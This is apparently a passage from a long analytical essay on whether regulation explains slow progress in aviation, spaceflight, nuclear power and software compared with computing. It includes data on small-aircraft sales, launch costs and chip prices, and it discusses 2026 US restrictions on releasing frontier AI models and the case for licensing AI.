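Boom has not yet flown Overture, its planned airliner for 60 to 80 passengers. It first fired the core of a prototype engine in November 2026, according to *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (Ryan, 2026). Boom had hoped to have Overture in service by 2029, but Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, which has agreed to buy some, said, "It's not going to happen in '29." *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the engine core will also power a 42-megawatt turbine for AI data centres, which could bring in money well before the airliner does.

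Boom's hardest problem so far has been the engine. Rolls-Royce stopped working with the company in 2022, and the other large engine makers showed no interest, so Boom had to develop its own. The ban on supersonic flight over land may have partly put them off. But Boom had been forecasting sales of more than 1,000 aircraft even when it expected them to fly below the speed of sound over land, and the engine makers evidently didn't believe the forecast.

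### Why Americans stopped buying small aircraft

American manufacturers shipped 17,811 general aviation aircraft in 1978, most of them small propeller aircraft. General aviation covers civil aircraft outside the airlines, from two-seat trainers to business jets. By 1994, annual shipments had fallen 95 per cent to 928. Hall blames lawsuits for the collapse. According to Thierer, Hall also blames regulation for aviation's slow progress more generally.

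Certification can't explain the fall itself. The most popular models already had type certificates, so their makers could legally build as many as they could sell without applying again. Cessna, for example, got its certificate for the four-seat 172 in 1955 and built tens of thousands before stopping production in 1986.

Lawsuits are a more plausible cause. By the industry's own count, product liability cost manufacturers about $24 million a year in the late 1970s and $210 million in 1985. The cost per aircraft shipped rose from about $1,300 to more than $100,000, which was more than the price of many small aircraft.

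But half of that increase came from falling sales. The total bill rose about ninefold, while the number of aircraft sold fell about ninefold. The bill did not shrink with sales because manufacturers could be sued over any aircraft they had ever built, including one that had been flying for 30 years.

The timing also points to weak demand. Shipments had already fallen to 4,266 by 1982, and that drop was four-fifths of the decline to 1994. Those were years of recession, expensive fuel and interest rates that reached 20 per cent, and few people need a private aircraft. Small aircraft also last for decades, so the thousands sold in the 1970s competed with new ones. The number of active American pilots fell from about 827,000 in 1980 to 654,000 in 1994, although higher prices probably discouraged some people from flying.

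Demand is therefore the explanation that best fits the collapse. Lawsuits help explain why sales kept falling after 1983, when the rest of the economy recovered. Cessna cited liability when it stopped making piston-engine aircraft.

### Sales after the rules changed

In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna had promised to open a new factory and resume deliveries of the 172 if the law passed, and it had done both by early 1997. American shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000. This is good evidence that liability had held the industry back, although the economy was also booming. But shipments in 2000 were still only 16 per cent of the 1978 figure, and by 2010, after the financial crisis, they had fallen to about 1,300.

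The law does not seem to have made flying more dangerous. Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok found in 2012 that accidents fell among the aircraft the law covered, probably because owners who could no longer sue the manufacturer took more care.

In 2017 the FAA replaced many detailed design requirements in its certification standards for small aeroplanes with general safety objectives, which companies can meet by following standards written by industry committees. If the change had a large effect, it should have produced a wave of new designs, but none has appeared. Manufacturers worldwide shipped nearly 1,800 piston-engine aeroplanes in 2024, up from about 1,000 in 2016, but most were designs that regulators had approved long before the change. Flight schools were also buying more aircraft because airlines needed pilots.

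Light-sport aircraft face even lighter rules. They need no type certificate, because the manufacturer itself declares that the aircraft meets an industry standard. When the FAA created the category in 2004, it limited these aircraft to two seats and about 600 kilograms. In July 2025 it replaced the weight limit with a limit on stalling speed (the lowest speed at which the wings can hold the aircraft up) and allowed four seats. The provisions for new aircraft took effect only in July 2026, so it is too early to measure any effect on production.

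The original light-sport category has a discouraging record. In 2007 Cessna announced a light-sport trainer, the Skycatcher, for about $110,000, and had it built in China to save money. The price rose to about $150,000, and Cessna gave up on it in 2013 after building fewer than 300. An aircraft can avoid most of the cost of certification and still be too expensive for its likely buyers.

### Aircraft that amateurs build

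Amateur-built aircraft are the closest thing to a comparison group. An aircraft needs no type or production certificate if its owner does most of the construction for education or recreation. An inspector checks the finished aircraft, and the owner must complete a period of test flights before carrying passengers. Americans own roughly 30,000 of these aircraft, many built from kits.

Some new ideas did reach amateurs first. Burt Rutan's VariEze, which first flew in 1975, had a foam and fibreglass structure at a time when almost all certified small aircraft were aluminium. The founders of Cirrus started out selling a composite kit in the 1980s and got a certificate for their first factory-built aircraft, the SR20, in 1998.

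Cockpit instruments show more directly that regulation kept a useful and affordable product out of certified aircraft. Amateurs had been using cheap electronic displays for years, while owners of certified aircraft had to buy approved equipment that cost several times as much. In 2016 the FAA approved one of the cheap displays for certified aircraft through a simplified procedure. Within months the electronics company Garmin had approval to sell a similar display for certified aircraft for about $2,150. Garmin sold a basic version to amateurs for about $1,200, although part of the price difference was due to extra hardware in the certified version.

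But amateur-built aircraft have not improved quickly, even though they don't need certification. Most still use air-cooled piston engines based on designs from the 1950s, although their builders may fit almost any engine. Rutan's Long-EZ, which first flew in 1979, still compares well with new kits on fuel use. This counts against the strong version of the regulation explanation, because a field with very light rules has also fallen far behind computing. It is not conclusive, because kit makers are too small to afford to develop a new engine, and a larger market for uncertified aircraft might have paid for one.

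Amateur-built aircraft are also more dangerous. In a 2012 study, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that they made up about 10 per cent of the American general aviation fleet but had 21 per cent of the fatal accidents. An amateur-built aircraft was therefore

(21 ÷ 10) ÷ (79 ÷ 90) ≈ 2.4 times

as likely as another general aviation aircraft to be in a fatal accident. Amateur-built aircraft also fly fewer hours, so the difference per hour is larger. Some of it comes from inexperienced builders and from pilots who are new to an unusual aircraft, which certification of the design alone would not prevent.

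Certification therefore explains why small aircraft stayed expensive and old-fashioned better than it explains why people stopped buying them.

### Cheaper rockets under a launch licence

SpaceX is a counterexample to Thiel's claim that only computing and finance were left open. Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center calculated in 2018 that the cost of sending a kilogram into low Earth orbit averaged $18,500 from 1970 to 2000, with little sign of falling, and was $54,500 on the Space Shuttle. He put the cost on SpaceX's Falcon 9 at about $2,700.

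That last figure is too low. It divides $62 million, the price of a launch after which SpaceX recovers the booster, by the 22,800 kilograms that the rocket can lift only if SpaceX throws the booster away. With recovery, Falcon 9 can carry about 17,500 kilograms, so the price is

$62 million ÷ 17,500 ≈ $3,500 per kilogram

| Launcher | Dollars per kilogram | Compared with Falcon 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | 54,500 | 15 times as much |
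| Average, 1970–2000 | 18,500 | 5 times as much |
| Falcon 9, booster recovered | 3,500 | |

The Shuttle also carried astronauts, so the average is a fairer starting point. From either starting point, the reduction is large for a physical technology. SpaceX's costs have fallen further than its prices. One of its executives said in 2020 that a launch cost the company $28 million, or about $1,600 a kilogram.

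Every commercial launch needed a federal licence during this period. Thiel's defenders can fairly reply that a launch licence is much easier to get than a type certificate. The FAA mainly checks that the launch won't endanger the public or national interests and that the company has enough insurance, not that the rocket works. The expected number of casualties among the public must be no more than 1 in 10,000 per launch, so a rocket that is quite likely to explode can get a licence if any explosion would happen over empty sea.

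Congress has barred the FAA until 2028 from writing most rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft, who instead sign a statement that they understand the risk. Airliner designers, however, must show that a catastrophic failure of any system is likely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. NASA sets its own safety requirements for flights carrying its astronauts, but as a customer rather than a regulator.

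SpaceX used this freedom to learn by trial and error. Its first three launches failed between 2006 and 2008, and it later crashed several boosters while learning to land them. An aircraft company could crash prototypes too, but it could not have sold flights to customers while it was still learning. This history supports the weak version of the regulation explanation, because the rocket regulator protected bystanders but still let the company learn this way.

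But light rules can't explain why costs fell when they did, because launch rules had already been light for decades while prices barely changed. Commercial licensing did not keep launches expensive before SpaceX either, since even the Shuttle never needed an FAA licence because the government operated it.

The way NASA bought rockets is a better explanation. It had traditionally used cost-plus contracts, which reimburse a company's expenses and add a fee, so the company gains little by saving money. From 2006 NASA instead paid SpaceX fixed amounts for reaching milestones, about $400 million in all. In December 2008, when SpaceX was almost out of money, NASA awarded it a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo flights. In 2011 NASA estimated that developing Falcon 9 in the traditional way would have cost the agency about $4 billion, while SpaceX reported spending about $300 million.

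Military orders fell after the Cold War, and in 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket businesses, which left the American government with little choice of who launched its large satellites. The cuts also put experienced engineers on the job market, where SpaceX could hire them. Its competitors faced the same licensing rules and could have hired the same engineers, but none cut launch prices by a similar amount.

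SpaceX also created much of its own demand. About two-thirds of its more than 130 Falcon launches in 2024 carried its own Starlink internet satellites. Reusing boosters saves little if a company flies only a few times a year, because it still has to pay for the factory and staff. A dependable customer, fixed prices and a high launch rate are therefore a more likely explanation for the fall in cost than any change in the rules.

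Licensing can still slow SpaceX down. In September 2024 the company complained that Starship, its largest rocket, had been ready for a fifth test flight since early August and that the FAA did not expect to approve it until late November. The FAA approved the flight on 12 October. A two-month delay hurts a company that learns by flying prototypes, but other factors explain why the launch industry had gone 30 years without much reduction in cost.

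## Computing and AI: light rules, other advantages and new restrictions

Thiel is right that computing companies have seldom needed permission to sell their products, and comparisons within software suggest that this freedom helped them innovate faster. But they also benefited from the American government, which was the industry's first big customer and forced the telephone monopoly to share its patents. In 2026 the government began restricting the release of the most advanced AI models, although AI progress has not visibly slowed so far.

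### The government as first customer

In *High-Technology Policies*, a 1984 study for the American Enterprise Institute, the economist Richard Nelson compared how five governments supported computing, civil aircraft and nuclear power. The American armed forces paid for almost all the exploratory research behind the first electronic computers. The US government was practically the only buyer of early computers and remained the main one into the early 1960s. Nelson found no sign that officials were trying to create a civilian industry.

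Private companies paid for most of the early research on semiconductors. The Defense Department funded some projects to shrink electronic circuits, but they failed. The companies that invented the integrated circuit, which puts many components on one chip, did so without direct government funding, but they knew the government would buy it in large numbers if it worked. Figures from John Tilton's 1971 history of the industry show that other customers quickly followed.

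| Year | Average price of an integrated circuit | Military share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1965 | $8.33 | 72% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 37% |

The price of chips fell by 95 per cent in six years. The government had bought them when hardly anyone else could afford to, so it paid for the most expensive stage of learning to make them cheaply.

Public money alone can't explain why computing did better than aerospace. In 1967, according to Nelson's figures, aircraft and space companies received 57 per cent of federal funding for industrial research, and electronics and electrical companies received 29 per cent.

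How the government spent the money probably mattered more. The Defense Department and NASA bought chips from any company with a better design, and some of the most important advances came from firms new to electronics. In nuclear power, the Atomic Energy Commission concentrated early on one family of reactors and pressed utilities to buy them. It then committed to one type of breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, and Congress kept funding that project until 1983. The British government subsidised more than a dozen airliner designs in the 1950s and 1960s, of which only the Viscount came close to commercial success.

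Letting companies compete is much easier when each attempt is cheap. A government can buy chips from five firms and drop the worst four, but building five full-size reactor designs would cost billions.

Light rules were not enough to build a strong computer industry in France or Britain. Neither country required a licence to sell computers, but their firms fell far behind American ones. The French government created a national computer company and a national chip company, but the computer company preferred American chips because they were more advanced. Japan was more successful. It protected its home market, as the Pentagon in effect did for American firms, but several Japanese companies competed within it. These comparisons show which countries' companies did well, not how fast the technology improved, since a French company could still buy a better American computer every year.

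Nelson doubted that other governments could copy the American success. In the 1950s and 1960s the armed forces happened to want small, reliable electronics that civilians later wanted too, and many analysts thought that military research had since become less useful to civilian industry.

### The 1956 consent decree and the telephone network

In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The 1956 settlement, a consent decree, required AT&T to license its existing patents to other American companies without charge. It also barred AT&T from businesses unrelated to telephones, except for government work, so the company could not sell computers or compete in the open market for transistors, which its laboratory had invented.

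The decree covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force. In a 2020 paper, Martin Watzinger and three colleagues compared how often later patents cited these with how often they cited similar patents owned by other companies. They found that the decree increased citations by other companies by roughly 17 per cent, and that young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

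Innovation did not increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T kept its monopoly. Free patents helped only where new companies could enter the market. The decree also contributed only modestly to computing, because AT&T had been licensing the transistor since 1952 for a $25,000 advance payment.

The consent decree fits the regulation explanation poorly, because the government restricted which markets one of the world's most inventive companies could enter, and others innovated more as a result. A later intervention may have done more harm. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger suggests that some technologies may never have been invented because antitrust action broke up AT&T's telephone system in the 1980s and scattered the researchers at Bell Labs.

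Other rules kept the telephone network open to computing companies. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission decided that AT&T could not stop customers from connecting other companies' harmless devices to its lines. In 1980 it chose to keep regulating basic telephone service but to leave data processing unregulated. Customers could therefore buy a modem from any maker and dial an online service without AT&T's permission. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. That law encouraged social media and online reviews, but it came too late to explain computing's progress in the 1970s and 1980s.

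For most of the 1990s, American companies did need prior approval to export one important kind of software, strong encryption. Netscape therefore gave most foreign customers a version of its browser with much weaker security than the American one.

### Software that needs approval

Flight-control software and phone apps run on similar chips and use similar programming languages, so comparing them shows more about the effect of regulation than comparing a phone with a reactor does.

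Companies usually get flight software approved by following an industry standard called DO-178C. It sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a crash, 26 for software whose failure would be a minor problem, and none for software that has no effect on safety. Consultants' estimates of the extra cost of certification range from about a quarter of the cost of developing the same program without it to more than double that cost.

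The difference in release rates is much greater. In 2011 an Amazon engineer said the company was deploying new code every 11.6 seconds on an average working day, across all its services. After regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, Boeing expected to have corrected software ready within weeks, but the FAA did not clear the aircraft to fly until November 2020. Some of that delay was useful because testing revealed further problems.

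Software that must not fail is expensive even without a regulator. In the mid-1990s NASA was spending about $35 million a year on the Space Shuttle's main flight program, which had 420,000 lines of code. That is

$35 million ÷ 420,000 ≈ $83 per line, every year

The last three versions had one known error each. NASA was the customer, and it wanted this level of care because an error could kill the crew. A company writing flight software would therefore bear much of the cost of certification even if no regulator required it.

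Cars help separate the effect of danger from the effect of prior approval. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government investigates afterwards if something goes wrong. Tesla can therefore send its cars new driver-assistance software over the internet every few weeks, although a fault could be fatal. This shows that danger alone doesn't force a company to release software slowly. In December 2023, after regulators had reviewed more than 900 crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars and corrected them with another software update.

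The FDA lets the maker of an AI medical device describe in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the agency agrees to the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. This allows faster updates and removes much of the incentive to leave an approved design alone.

Prior approval therefore slows software development, which supports the weak version of the regulation explanation. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody has built the same program both with and without certification.

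### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It limits how companies may collect and use personal data, but it doesn't make them seek approval before releasing an app. Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues measured its effect in a 2022 working paper, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

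Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the loss of new apps probably matters more. If one new app in 10,000 becomes a hit and nobody can predict which, halving the number of new apps halves the number of hits. If developers could predict the hits, the law would mostly prevent apps that few people would have used. Janssen and her colleagues used an economic model that allows for this uncertainty, and estimated that the law would reduce users' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run. The estimate excludes the value of better privacy.

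Critics can object that the study has no good comparison group, since the law applies to any developer with European users. Google was also removing poor apps and raising its technical requirements in 2018, which could account for some of the exits. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, writing about European technology in general, puts more blame on Europe's fragmented market, weak venture funding, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent. These problems all predate 2018, so they can't explain a sudden fall in new apps that year.

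Another study, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, did have a comparison group. It found that after the law took effect, venture investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones, at least at first. The privacy law probably reduced innovation in apps, though possibly by less than the estimated half. If so, software is as sensitive to costly rules as physical products are, and its freedom from them was a real advantage.

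### Whether regulated industries will limit AI's effect on growth

People also use the regulation explanation in two arguments about AI and the future. The first is that AI can't speed up the whole economy if regulators hold back the industries that need it most. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI was in effect already illegal in most of the economy, because medicine, education, housing and government are so heavily regulated or controlled.

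The economics behind this is simple. Suppose that an economy has two equally important parts, and that people can't easily replace the output of one with the output of the other. A standard formula for total output is then

output = 1 ÷ (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

where A and B are the productivity of the two parts, both starting at 1. If AI makes the first part 1,000 times as productive and the second doesn't change, output only doubles. If the second part also becomes twice as productive, output quadruples. The slow part ends up mattering much more than the fast one.

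Recent models give very different estimates of how much AI will add. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI could profitably take over or assist with about 4.6 per cent of work within ten years and cut its cost by about 14.4 per cent. The gain in productivity is

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.7 per cent over the whole decade

This is probably far too low now, because he relied on studies of early chatbots, and AI agents can already do many tasks that those chatbots could not. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti allow for much more automation, including of research itself. They still find that output would be only 4 per cent higher in 2040, and 19 per cent higher in 2060, than if growth had not accelerated, because the tasks still done by humans would limit total output. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that growth could become about ten times faster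 if AI replaced most human labour, but they listed regulation as one of the main reasons to doubt this.

None of these models shows that regulation is the main obstacle. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a task could stay slow because the law requires a human, because customers prefer one, or because no machine can do it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also see limits besides regulation. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations can change. Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, even a company that needs no one's permission may take years to reorganise its work around AI. They also want institutions to reform, so they don't treat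 the obstacles as permanent.

*The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) uses medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone redesigns them. Suppose a drug needs five years of discovery and laboratory work, six years of trials and one year of official review. If AI made the first stage instant, the total would fall from 12 years to seven. Abolishing the review as well would save only one more year. The trials are the bottleneck, partly because regulators require them and partly because it takes time to see whether patients get better.

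### Licensing AI and the comparison with reactors

The second argument is that licensing would slow AI as it slowed nuclear power. Opponents of licensing usually offer this as a warning, but Heninger uses it to reassure people who fear that a long halt to AI development would require a global police state or leave humanity poor and in danger. He writes that if people in 1978 had been told the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023, they might have expected a war or an economic collapse. Instead, the NRC kept adding requirements until reactors were too expensive, while the rest of the economy kept growing.

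He gives other examples of technologies that ordinary institutions have held back, including geoengineering research and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He also argues that innovation seldom moves abroad when one country suppresses it, because it depends on a few cities with the right mix of skills, money and institutions. AI is harder to control because models are easy to copy and researchers can work remotely. But training an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, and only a few companies can make the necessary chips, which gives governments something to control.

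The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. Heninger admits in a note that his dates are slightly unfair, because they run from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another. One reactor begun in 1973 opened in 2016. Utilities also cancelled many reactors because demand for electricity had slowed, whereas demand for AI is growing quickly, so an AI regulator would have to suppress a booming industry, which the NRC never had to do.

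Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts, considers what would happen if a government stopped AI development and later allowed it again. Some researchers fear that AI would leap ahead, because computer chips would have kept improving during the pause. Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a similar leap after an outside interruption. The closest case was the land speed record, which stalled when the Second World War began and jumped in the 1960s once cars had jet engines. He concludes that AI would probably resume at its old pace or more slowly. He adds that governments seldom lift a ban completely, so there are few cases to learn from.

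How much a licence would slow AI depends on how long it took to get. If every model waited 30 days, customers would get each improvement 30 days late, but AI could keep improving at the same rate, since developers could work on the next model while they waited. A long wait would be far more damaging. If AI costs keep falling 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then during an 18-month review, the NRC's target for reactors, the cost of matching a model would fall by a factor of

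13^1.5 ≈ 47

A company that waited that long would be selling a model that an unlicensed foreign rival could match for about 2 per cent of the price. Few investors would pay to train such a model.

Supporters of licensing argue that some harms are too large to deal with afterwards. Tesla's approach of releasing first and correcting later works only if the first mistake is survivable. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. Even if the courts made it pay everything it had, it would have too little reason to be careful. A company also can't recall a model that it has let people download.

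These are good reasons to check the most dangerous models before release, but they don't justify licensing ordinary software or making a review longer than the tests require.

### The American restrictions of 2026

The United States now has a voluntary system that is close to licensing. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The order explicitly ruled out a mandatory system.

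| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities |
| 2 June | Trump signed the executive order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Anthropic |
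| 8 July | The administration reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but kept it secret |

The June restrictions used export-control law, which normally limits what companies may send or show to foreigners. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it had to withdraw both models everywhere. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who objects that the government has enormous power over AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the export rules apply to AI models. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have covered the models themselves, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025.

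Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if the company breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

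Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the programme is voluntary in name only. When the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the administration's goals, reaches the same conclusion.

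In October, Conner returned to the subject in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether companies may also share their models with foreign governments.

This secrecy could do more harm than the delays. Medical device approval became much faster once the regulator published what it wanted, but an AI company can't design a model to meet criteria it hasn't seen. A new company without contacts in Washington is at a particular disadvantage. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the administration's changes of mind undermine safety as well.

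Many critics of the June measures still want the government to have some power over model releases. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees with Anthropic that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but calls the present system arbitrary and suspects that it was partly retaliation for Anthropic's fight with the administration over military uses of its models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the order's planned government benchmark for when a model becomes dangerous a good basis for a mandatory system. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

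### Whether AI has slowed

No slowdown is visible yet. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and OpenAI waited at least 12 days to release GPT-5.6 widely, but OpenAI and Fable 5's developer had both released stronger models by the end of November. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) forecast in June that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

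Five months is too short to settle the matter. Developers had probably planned most of their autumn releases before June, and they can keep using an unreleased model in their own research. Any early damage would be easier to see in the time between finishing a model and releasing it, and in the number of new companies that try to build one. When medical devices were costly to approve, small firms dropped out first, so the first thing to look for would be a fall in new AI developers while the largest companies carried on as before.

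## Explanations that do not depend on regulation

Light regulation and government purchases helped computing, but chips also improved for a physical reason that doesn't apply to reactors or airliners. This physical difference probably explains more of the gap with computing than regulation does. It doesn't explain why American reactors became more expensive, and neither do most of the other rival explanations.

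### Why smaller transistors were better in every way

Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the main rule in 1974. If engineers halve every dimension of a transistor and also halve its voltage, four transistors fit where one did before. Each switches about twice as fast and uses about a quarter of the power. The same area of chip therefore does

4 × 2 = 8 times as much computation

without using more power in total. The cost of making a chip depends largely on its area, so each computation gets cheaper too. Engineers in most fields have to give up some speed to save money or energy, but chip designers gained all three at once.

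The power savings largely ended around 2005, because transistors leaked too much current at lower voltages. Processor speeds have risen fairly slowly since then because of this physical limit, not regulation, and companies have put more processors on each chip instead.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) compares how performance changes with size in different technologies. If s is the length that engineers change, the computation a chip can do in a given volume varies with s^(−3). A blast furnace's output per dollar varies roughly with s, and an engine's power per unit of volume rises no faster than that. A 10 per cent change in s therefore improves a chip by at least 33 per cent and a furnace or engine by at most about 10 per cent. Furnaces also have less room to change, because they improve by getting bigger. Chipmakers have shrunk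 their smallest features several hundredfold since 1971, but nobody could make a furnace several hundred times as wide.

Basnet and Magee conclude that technical causes explain at least part, and possibly most, of the difference in improvement rates between fields. However, their model leaves out regulation and assumes that every new idea is immediately available to everyone. The model shows that physics could produce a large gap, but can't measure how much regulation adds.

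### Tasks that cannot shrink

Engineers can make the hardware that stores a bit of information as small as their technology allows, but aircraft still have to carry people who are at least as large as they were in 1970, and boiling a litre of water still takes the same amount of energy.

For power stations, the laws of heat also limit the possible gains. The steam in a typical reactor reaches about 560 kelvins, and the cooling water is at about 300. The largest share of the heat that any engine could turn into electricity at those temperatures is

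1 − 300 ÷ 560 ≈ 46 per cent

Existing plants manage about 33 per cent, so a perfect engine would produce only 40 per cent more electricity from the same heat.

For vehicles, the main obstacle is air resistance, or drag:

drag = ½ × air density × speed² × frontal area × drag coefficient

For a vehicle of a given shape, doubling the speed in the same air quadruples the drag and the energy needed to overcome it for each kilometre. The engine also has to deliver that energy in half the time, so it needs eight times the power.

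Aircraft can avoid much of this penalty by flying higher. Where the air is a quarter as dense, an aircraft can fly twice as fast with the same lift and drag. Airliners went from about 300 kilometres an hour in the 1930s to 900 in the late 1950s partly by climbing into thinner air. Near the speed of sound (about 1,060 kilometres an hour at cruising altitude), shock waves add another kind of drag that climbing doesn't remove. Concorde flew faster than sound, but it used much more fuel to do so. The Boeing 707 was already flying at 85 per cent of the speed of sound when it entered service in 1958, 15 years before the American ban on supersonic flight. Physics therefore explains when airliner speeds stopped rising better than regulation does.

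Physical limits don't explain the cost of building reactors, since South Korea faced the same limits as the United States and its costs fell by about half.

### Parts that affect one another

Some designs are also harder to improve because changing one part means changing others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) built a simple model of this in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. An engineer redesigns a randomly chosen part, which changes the cost of that part and of every part connected to it. The engineer keeps the new design only if the combined cost of these parts falls.

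Suppose that each part's cost can be anything from 0 to 1 and has already fallen to 0.1. If the part affects only itself, a random redesign has a 10 per cent chance of lowering the cost. If it affects three parts, counting itself, the chance is

0.3^3 ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 0.45 per cent

or about 1 in 220. In the simplest version of the model, where every change affects d parts, each doubling of the number of attempts eventually saves 1 − 2^(−1/d) of the cost.

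| Parts affected by each change | Cost saved per doubling of attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 6 | 11% |
| 10 | 7% |

The total number of parts doesn't affect this long-run rate of improvement, so a chip with billions of transistors can improve quickly if designers can change one section without disturbing the rest. But a single part connected to many others can hold back the whole product, which then improves in rare jumps.

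The engineer Daniel Whitney, whose work Basnet and Magee draw on, argues that machines carrying a lot of power are inherently hard to divide into independent parts. A motor and the machine it drives have to suit each other, or they waste energy. Chips work with so little power that designers can waste some of it to keep circuits from affecting one another. Aircraft parts often do several jobs to save weight, as when a wing also holds the fuel.

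In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) tested the theory on 27 technologies. They took about 100 patents for each and counted six words that often signal conflicts between parts, including "prevent", "failure" and "undesirable". Technologies whose patents used fewer of these words improved faster, with a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation. Aircraft patents had the most such words and CT scanner patents the fewest.

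I doubt that this measures only complexity. Aircraft engineers may write about failure so often because a failure can kill people, or because regulators make them prove that they have prevented it. The slowest fields in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* also count against the theory, because they include handles, candles and coat hangers, which have few parts but improve by an estimated 3 per cent a year. The fixed size of the task explains their slow improvement better, since a hanger has to fit a coat.

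Regulation can also add to a design's complexity. If replacing a valve means redoing the safety analysis for a whole cooling system, the rules have connected parts that engineers might otherwise have changed separately. But costs can't rise in McNerney and colleagues' model, because the engineer rejects every change that makes the product more expensive. American utilities had to make the changes that regulators required, even when they raised costs.

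### Small units and large ones

Factories make solar panels and batteries by the million, while construction crews build large reactors one at a time on different sites. In 2020, Charlie Wilson and his colleagues compared energy technologies and found that those with smaller units tended to have higher learning rates. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, found that nuclear plants exceeded their budgets by 120 per cent on average and solar farms by 1 per cent.

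Smaller units also provide more practice. A hundred gigawatts of capacity takes about 100 large reactors or 250 million 400-watt solar panels. Counting from the first unit, the total number built doubles fewer than seven times for reactors and about 28 times for panels. If each doubling cut the cost of a unit by 10 per cent, the last reactor would cost half as much as the first, and the last panel about 5 per cent as much. Panels produce much less electricity than reactors of the same capacity, but making up the difference would add only about two doublings.

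Companies that design small reactors hope to gain the same advantage, but they start with a handicap. By the engineers' rule that total cost rises with capacity to the power of 0.6, a 300-megawatt reactor costs

0.3^0.6 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 1.6 times

as much per kilowatt as a 1,000-megawatt one. At a 10 per cent learning rate, a company would have to build about 24 small reactors to match the first large one.

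Wind turbines are a partial exception to the rule about unit size. They have grown from less than 100 kilowatts in the early 1980s to several megawatts, and the electricity they produce has become much cheaper. But factories still make most of their parts, and a wind farm uses many copies of the same turbine.

Part of the disadvantage of large units comes from regulation. A laboratory can certify a solar panel design once, and the factory can then sell millions of panels, but every large reactor needs a licence for its own site. Even without licences, reactor builders would have far fewer examples to learn from.

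### What it costs to try something

Engineers learn faster when each attempt is cheap and quick. The figures below are rough, and the reactor figures come from the new units at Vogtle.

| Field | One trial | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A new version of an app | Almost nothing | Minutes to days |
| Chips | A revised design on an advanced production line | Tens of millions of dollars | 3 to 6 months |
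| Rockets | A Starship test flight | Around $100 million | 1 to several months |
| Reactors | A full-size plant of a new design | About $12 billion | About 10 years |

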